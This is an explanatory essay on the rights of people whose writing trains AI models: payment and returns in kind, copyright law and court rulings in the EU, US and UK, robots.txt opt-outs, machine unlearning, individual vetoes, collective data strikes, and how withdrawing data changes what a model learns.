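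The trust's weakness is that developers already have copies of the web. It would need a law to stop them from using those copies or scraping the pages again, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would take substantial political will. They also worry that developers may come to rely on training data written by AI, as OpenAI already does in part. A trust that treats the web as a commons would also license the novelist's books, although she wants to keep them out.

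Developers could also give back in kind. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) suggest requiring developers to add high-quality data to the commons and help pay for shared monitoring and auditing. They also propose part-ownership for people or communities that supply data for fine-tuning. The pharmacist might then hold a few shares in the company whose model she helped train, and those shares would gain value if the model did well, even if it took over her work. The radio archive might get back accurate transcripts of its recordings, which would be more useful to a school than a small royalty.

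Money alone may not keep the commons going. Huang and Siddarth describe a "paradox of reuse", in which people get a website's information from a model, stop visiting the site, and so stop adding to it. A grant could keep the engineer's forum online for another ten years, but it wouldn't bring anyone there to ask a question. The developer would have to include links to the forum in its model's answers, which costs very little.

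Free or open access to the model is the broadest return, since it also reaches people who supplied no data. At OpenAI's March 2023 price for businesses, even ten cents bought about 37,500 words of ChatGPT's output. But free access most helps people who already have a good internet connection and whose language the model handles well. A developer that releases a model completely also gives up control over how people use it, which Chan and colleagues warn could make it harder for a society to restrict uses it considers harmful.

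## Can contributors refuse or withdraw, and what happens if they do?

The crime novelist would rather keep her books out of AI models than receive a few dollars a year for them. If a developer learns of her refusal before training, it can leave the books out and lose almost nothing. After training, nobody has a reliable way to remove what the model learned from them.

### What the law allows by default

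The European Union permits training unless the rightsholder objects. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. Rightsholders can opt out, and online they should do so in a machine-readable form. They cannot opt out of mining by universities and museums for scientific research.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and obeying these reservations. They must also publish a summary of their training data, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, wherever the training takes place. A developer that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

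It is less clear what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a huge index of online pictures for AI training. A stock photo site that displayed his picture had banned automated downloading, but only in an ordinary sentence of its terms. Kneschke lost his appeal in Hamburg in December 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that software could act on such a sentence in 2021. Language models can now read such sentences easily, so the same words might count if published today.

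American law gives the novelist no opt-out. She would have to sue, and the developer could reply that its copying was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors such as whether the new use is "transformative", meaning that it has a different purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). The piracy ruling led to the company's $1.5 billion settlement.

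In the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about what could count as such evidence. Alsup compared competition from machine-written books to competition from schoolchildren who are taught to write well, whereas Chhabria thought large numbers of machine-written books could damage the market for human ones. A novelist with falling sales might therefore do better before a judge like Chhabria. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both rulings depend on the facts of their cases. The US Copyright Office had already said in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

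The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, and trained it on about 25,000 memos written by contractors. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from judgments. The contractors based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and the trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit on 29 September that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters's and hoped to compete directly with it.

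The opinion calls the dispute an ordinary copyright case and notes that ROSS's system was not generative. The system returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) argues that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. ROSS, which closed its service in 2021, plans to seek another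 hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York are closer to the novelist's situation. OpenAI's side has asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. In October, Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief arguing that training isn't transformative and that a market for AI licences already exists, so unlicensed training costs authors sales. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that the general question was still open on 5 November.

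Britain's existing exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In March 2026 the government stopped favouring a broad exception with an opt-out, and it now proposes no exception for AI training, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A company that trained a commercial model in Britain without licences would take a serious legal risk, but most companies train elsewhere. In a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that an image generator that stores no copies of its training pictures isn't itself an infringing copy. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

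British authors don't yet know what will replace the abandoned plan. On 13 October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the minister she believed was responsible, asking which department is in charge and noting that the government hasn't said how it will regulate (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with over 10,000 signatures, asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works in training data, but the government promised only to look at best practice. Australia is considering an opt-out exemption similar to the one Britain dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

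### Opting in, opting out and telling the crawler

Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use work only from people who have agreed. An opt-out rule also lets it use the work of people who have done nothing, and excludes only the work of those who have refused.

Suppose 20 of 100 authors object to training and 80 don't mind, but only a quarter of each group responds. With an opt-out rule, 5 authors refuse and the developer uses the work of the other 95, including 15 who object. With an opt-in rule, 20 authors agree and the developer loses the work of 60 who wouldn't have minded. An opt-in rule is better when using someone's material against their wishes is a serious wrong and asking is easy, as with private chats. For public web pages, an opt-out rule is easier to defend if people know about it and can use it.

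Many contributors can't refuse or withdraw. The usual way to signal refusal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to avoid. An operator can use two lines to bar OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from the whole site. Each additional crawler needs its own entry, unless the operator bars them all, including the search engine crawlers that bring in visitors. The heating engineer can't edit his forum's file. The novelist can edit her own website's file, but that doesn't affect a copy of her book that somebody posted elsewhere.

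The signal also can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Under the 2022 technical standard for robots.txt, the file's rules don't control access. In late 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the file. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, can stop a crawler by refusing to deliver the page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

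Crawlers vary widely in how well they obey robots.txt. In a 2025 study, Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University monitored 130 bots that identified themselves on the university's websites. For 40 days the researchers changed the file's instructions and recorded what the bots did. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025.

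TollBit's figure probably overstates how often bots collecting training data disobey, since many bots fetch a page to answer one user's question. Cloudflare tested bots of this second kind in August 2025 by creating new websites that barred all bots and then asking AI services about them. Perplexity, an AI search company, still gave details of the pages, and Cloudflare traced some of its visits to a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. OpenAI's bot stopped when it read the file. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user isn't a crawler and that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic.

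### Taking data out of a trained model

A developer can remove the novelist's influence completely by deleting her books and training the model again from the start. For a large model, doing this after every request would be prohibitively expensive. But developers frequently train new models, so they can leave her books out of the next one. This is a reasonable way to honour most withdrawals, but if an older model was used to generate training material for the new one, some of what it learned from her books may be passed on.

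Another approach is to train the model in separable parts. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into shards, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 shards, the developer has to retrain on only a twentieth of the data when one person withdraws. This helps less as more people withdraw. If 50 people withdraw at random, an average of 92% of the shards are affected (1 − 0.95^50), so the developer has to retrain almost everything. A language model trained on a twentieth of the data is also much weaker than one trained on all of it.

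FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, suits large data owners better. Each owner trains a module on its own data and adds it to a shared model trained on public text. An owner can later remove its module without anyone having to retrain the model. A newspaper or the radio archive could use FlexOlmo, but it offers little to the engineer, who has no module of his own. Removing a module also doesn't remove copies of the owner's material from the public text.

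Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the withdrawn data, without retraining it from scratch. A simple method reverses the usual training step, which makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Developers also train the model on material it should keep, so that it doesn't forget everything else.

Current methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model fall well short of that goal. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of them on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most at least partly stopped the model from repeating passages, but all but one left strong evidence that the text had been in the training data. The methods also damaged the models' general abilities and worked poorly when there were repeated removal requests, which a developer with thousands of contributors would receive constantly.

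Material that a model seems to have forgotten can also return. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and compressed them by storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to save memory. The models retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and about 83% afterwards. This is probably because unlearning changes the parameters only slightly. If it moves a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. In another 2024 study, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of a model's suppressed knowledge of dangerous subjects by training it further on ten unrelated examples.

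Leaving data out before training works much better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from a model's training data, and 10,000 steps of further training on that subject did not give the model the missing knowledge. Their result concerns specialised knowledge, but a novelist's style may be harder to isolate.

If a developer can't remove what the model has learned, it can filter what the model writes. A filter might compare each answer with the novelist's books and block long matching passages. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a perfect filter of exact matches lets slightly altered passages through, for example when a user asks for different capitalisation or spacing. Filters can help someone who mainly objects to copying or imitation, but not someone who objects to having been in the training data.

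Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. European data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they too could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data if milder measures wouldn't suffice.

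Everalbum lost one feature of a photo app, but deleting a foundation model would affect millions of users who had done nothing wrong. It would also give a single claimant great bargaining power. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train and a licence for the novelist's books would have cost $30,000. If she could have the model deleted, the developer might pay her millions not to do so. American courts can avoid this because they don't have to grant an order every time they find copyright infringement. Since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on patents, judges have generally considered whether money would be an adequate remedy and how an order would affect the public.

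### A thousand people with a veto

A veto over the whole model, unlike a veto over one's own data, quickly becomes unworkable as more people hold it.

If training requires the consent of all 1,000 people who hold rights in a training set, and each independently agrees with a probability of 0.999, the probability that the project goes ahead is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 holders it falls to about 0.005%, so the project almost certainly fails even though nearly all of them would agree to it.

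If the same 1,000 people can each withhold only their own data, the developer expects to lose one contribution and train on the other 999. If all contributions are the same size, each refusal removes about 0.1% of the data.

Real people don't decide independently, and some refuse only to get a better price. Suppose the project is worth $10 million and 999 holders have accepted $5,000 each, just under $5 million in total. If the last holder can stop the project, she can ask for almost all of the remaining $5 million. Every holder can foresee this and so has a reason to sign last. Property developers have the same problem when they need every plot on a street. If the last holder can veto only the use of her own data, she can ask for no more than that data is worth to the model.

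A full veto makes more sense when few people would hold it and the model is mainly about them. For example, elders could reasonably have the power to stop a singing model built entirely on their families' songs. A people that refuses through its own institutions also makes one decision rather than thousands of individual ones, although its members may disagree about it. Neither reason applies to a general-purpose model trained on the writing of millions of strangers.

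### Withdrawing together

Letting a contributor withhold or withdraw her data respects her wishes but gives her almost no bargaining power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a language model's error that more data can reduce is proportional to *D*^−0.28, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. If contributors withdraw a share *f* of the text, that part grows by a factor of (1 − *f*)^−0.28.

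| Share of text withdrawn | Increase in the error that data can reduce |
|---|---|
| One seven-millionth (the novelist's books) | 0.000004% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 91% |

Even these figures overstate the effect of a mass withdrawal, because developers can reuse the remaining text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text.

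But the formula treats all text alike. If two forums explain the same boiler repairs, the developer needs only one of them. Withdrawal therefore works best when a group holds nearly all the good sources on a subject. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues measured the effect of withdrawal by training models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from websites that had opted out. Obeying the opt-outs made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. A large group of bloggers might therefore have less power than a few medical publishers.

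Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen studied "data strikes" in 2019 by removing groups of users from public datasets of ratings, such as film ratings, and measuring how much worse a recommendation system became. They concluded that strikes could be effective, especially if users could withdraw past data as well as stop supplying new data. The result doesn't carry over directly to foundation models, because a recommendation system depends much more on its own users' data than a foundation model does on any one group's writing.

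In two protests, contributors could withhold only their future work because the platforms kept their old posts. In June 2023 volunteers closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities because the company had begun charging heavily for access to its data. Reddit justified the charges partly by citing AI companies' free use of posts. It threatened to replace the volunteers, and most communities reopened. In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, deleted or defaced their answers after the site announced a deal with OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

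Hollywood's screenwriters had more success by withholding future work. Their 148-day strike in 2023 won limits on studios' use of AI, and their union reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts is unlawful. The writers already had a union, a few large employers to negotiate with, and skills those employers needed every week.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want to give other producers of information similar strength. They start from the old economic problem that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero and producers can't recover their costs. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopoly have kept the price up or paid for the work in other ways. AI weakens some of these protections because it can extract what is useful from a text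 without copying the wording that copyright covers. If this continues, they argue, most of the value of information will go to the few organisations with enough capital to exploit it, and other people will have little reason to produce more.

They propose that journalists, researchers and artists form joint ventures across their industries, and that other communities pool the data they generate. Each group would appoint a trusted organisation to negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses of the resulting models. Members would try to publish in ways that prevent companies from getting the material without an agreement. Researchers would develop better estimates of what data is worth. Governments would clarify competition law, since independent sellers who agree on a price may be running an illegal cartel.

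Bargaining in groups eases the holdout problem. If ten organisations each have a 95% chance of reaching a deal, all ten will reach one about 60% of the time, and the developer can still train a model if one refuses. Contributors can also ask for more than money this way. The engineer's forum could make links back to its pages a condition of the deal, which the engineer could never obtain alone.

No group has yet shown that the proposal works for a general-purpose model. It is most promising for material that developers don't already have, such as future news, scientific data and chats. A group strong enough to make developers pay may also be strong enough to overcharge users or exclude newcomers from its profession. Vincent and colleagues reply that regulation alone would be slow, hard to coordinate between countries and vulnerable to AI companies' political influence. That is a good reason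 to let contributors organise, but someone would still have to supervise the organisations.

### Does refusal help the companies that already have the data?

Blocking future collection doesn't remove the copies that companies already have. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains and found that, in the year to April 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set from 2019. Among its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Companies that had already collected those pages could keep their copies unless the law required otherwise, but a new company that followed the restrictions couldn't collect them.

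Large platforms with a search engine also have leverage over publishers that other AI developers lack. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in an American antitrust case that Google could train AI for its search products on pages whose publishers had opted out of its other AI training. According to a company document, removing opted-out material had cut one dataset from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. Publishers who wanted to keep their pages out of AI search had to block Google's search crawler as well, and few can do without the readers it brings them.

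These objections to the present rules on refusal are serious, but most of the problem comes from exempting old copies and bundling search with AI. The developers of Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities released in 2025, checked websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and removed pages from sites that now refused, even if the pages came from crawls made years earlier. If every developer had to do this, those with the oldest archives would lose much of their advantage. Authorities could check compliance only if developers kept good records and disclosed them.

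The Apertus project and the general-knowledge results from Fan and colleagues also suggest that an open developer can respect refusals and still build a useful model. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, provides a stricter test. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it in 2025 matched the performance of Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. The Llama models were by then about two years old or more, and the largest companies were far ahead. Small developers can therefore train models without unlicensed books, though those models will probably be somewhat worse.

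Licensing is a bigger threat to small developers than outright refusal, which denies the data to every developer. A publisher that licenses its work only to companies that can pay $25 million shuts out universities and start-ups. An exception for research, like the one in EU law, reduces this harm, and licence fees that rise with a developer's revenue would too.

### When refusing costs influence

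People who withdraw their writing also remove what the model would have learned from it. Suppose that 10 of 100 forum posts about gas valves tell people to leave the valve alone. If the engineer and four others who gave that advice withdraw their posts, only 5 of the remaining 95 posts give it, and a model trained on them gives it about 5% of the time instead of 10%. Withdrawing therefore makes bad advice slightly more likely, though worry about bad advice was one of the engineer's reasons for objecting to the training.

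Something similar may be happening with news. Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9% of sites known for misinformation. Careful publishers naturally refuse more often because they have more to lose from free copying. A developer that obeyed robots.txt and did nothing else would get a worse sample of the news.

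A developer can correct for some of this by giving more weight to reliable sources, buying licences from publishers whose work is missing, and training the model afterwards to be careful with doubtful claims. It could also survey the people who refused. The loss is harder to repair when the missing material contains knowledge or a way of speaking that few other people have. For example, if most speakers of a dialect withdrew their recordings, a developer could not teach a model to understand them by giving it written principles.

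People who refuse usually give up little influence over a model, and later training may override that influence anyway. A novelist who withdraws their books loses almost nothing. Someone who withdraws a private medical chat cares little whether the opinions in it shape the model. Groups lose the most by refusing when their members share a distinctive outlook and care more about how a model behaves than about who has their data.

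Such a group could refuse conditionally. The engineer's forum might keep its new posts out of training until a developer agreed to link to its pages and let experienced members review the model's answers about gas. If the developer declined, the forum would have to decide whether to keep withholding its posts. If it did, people would still ask the model about boilers, and the model would have learned from the forums that stayed in.
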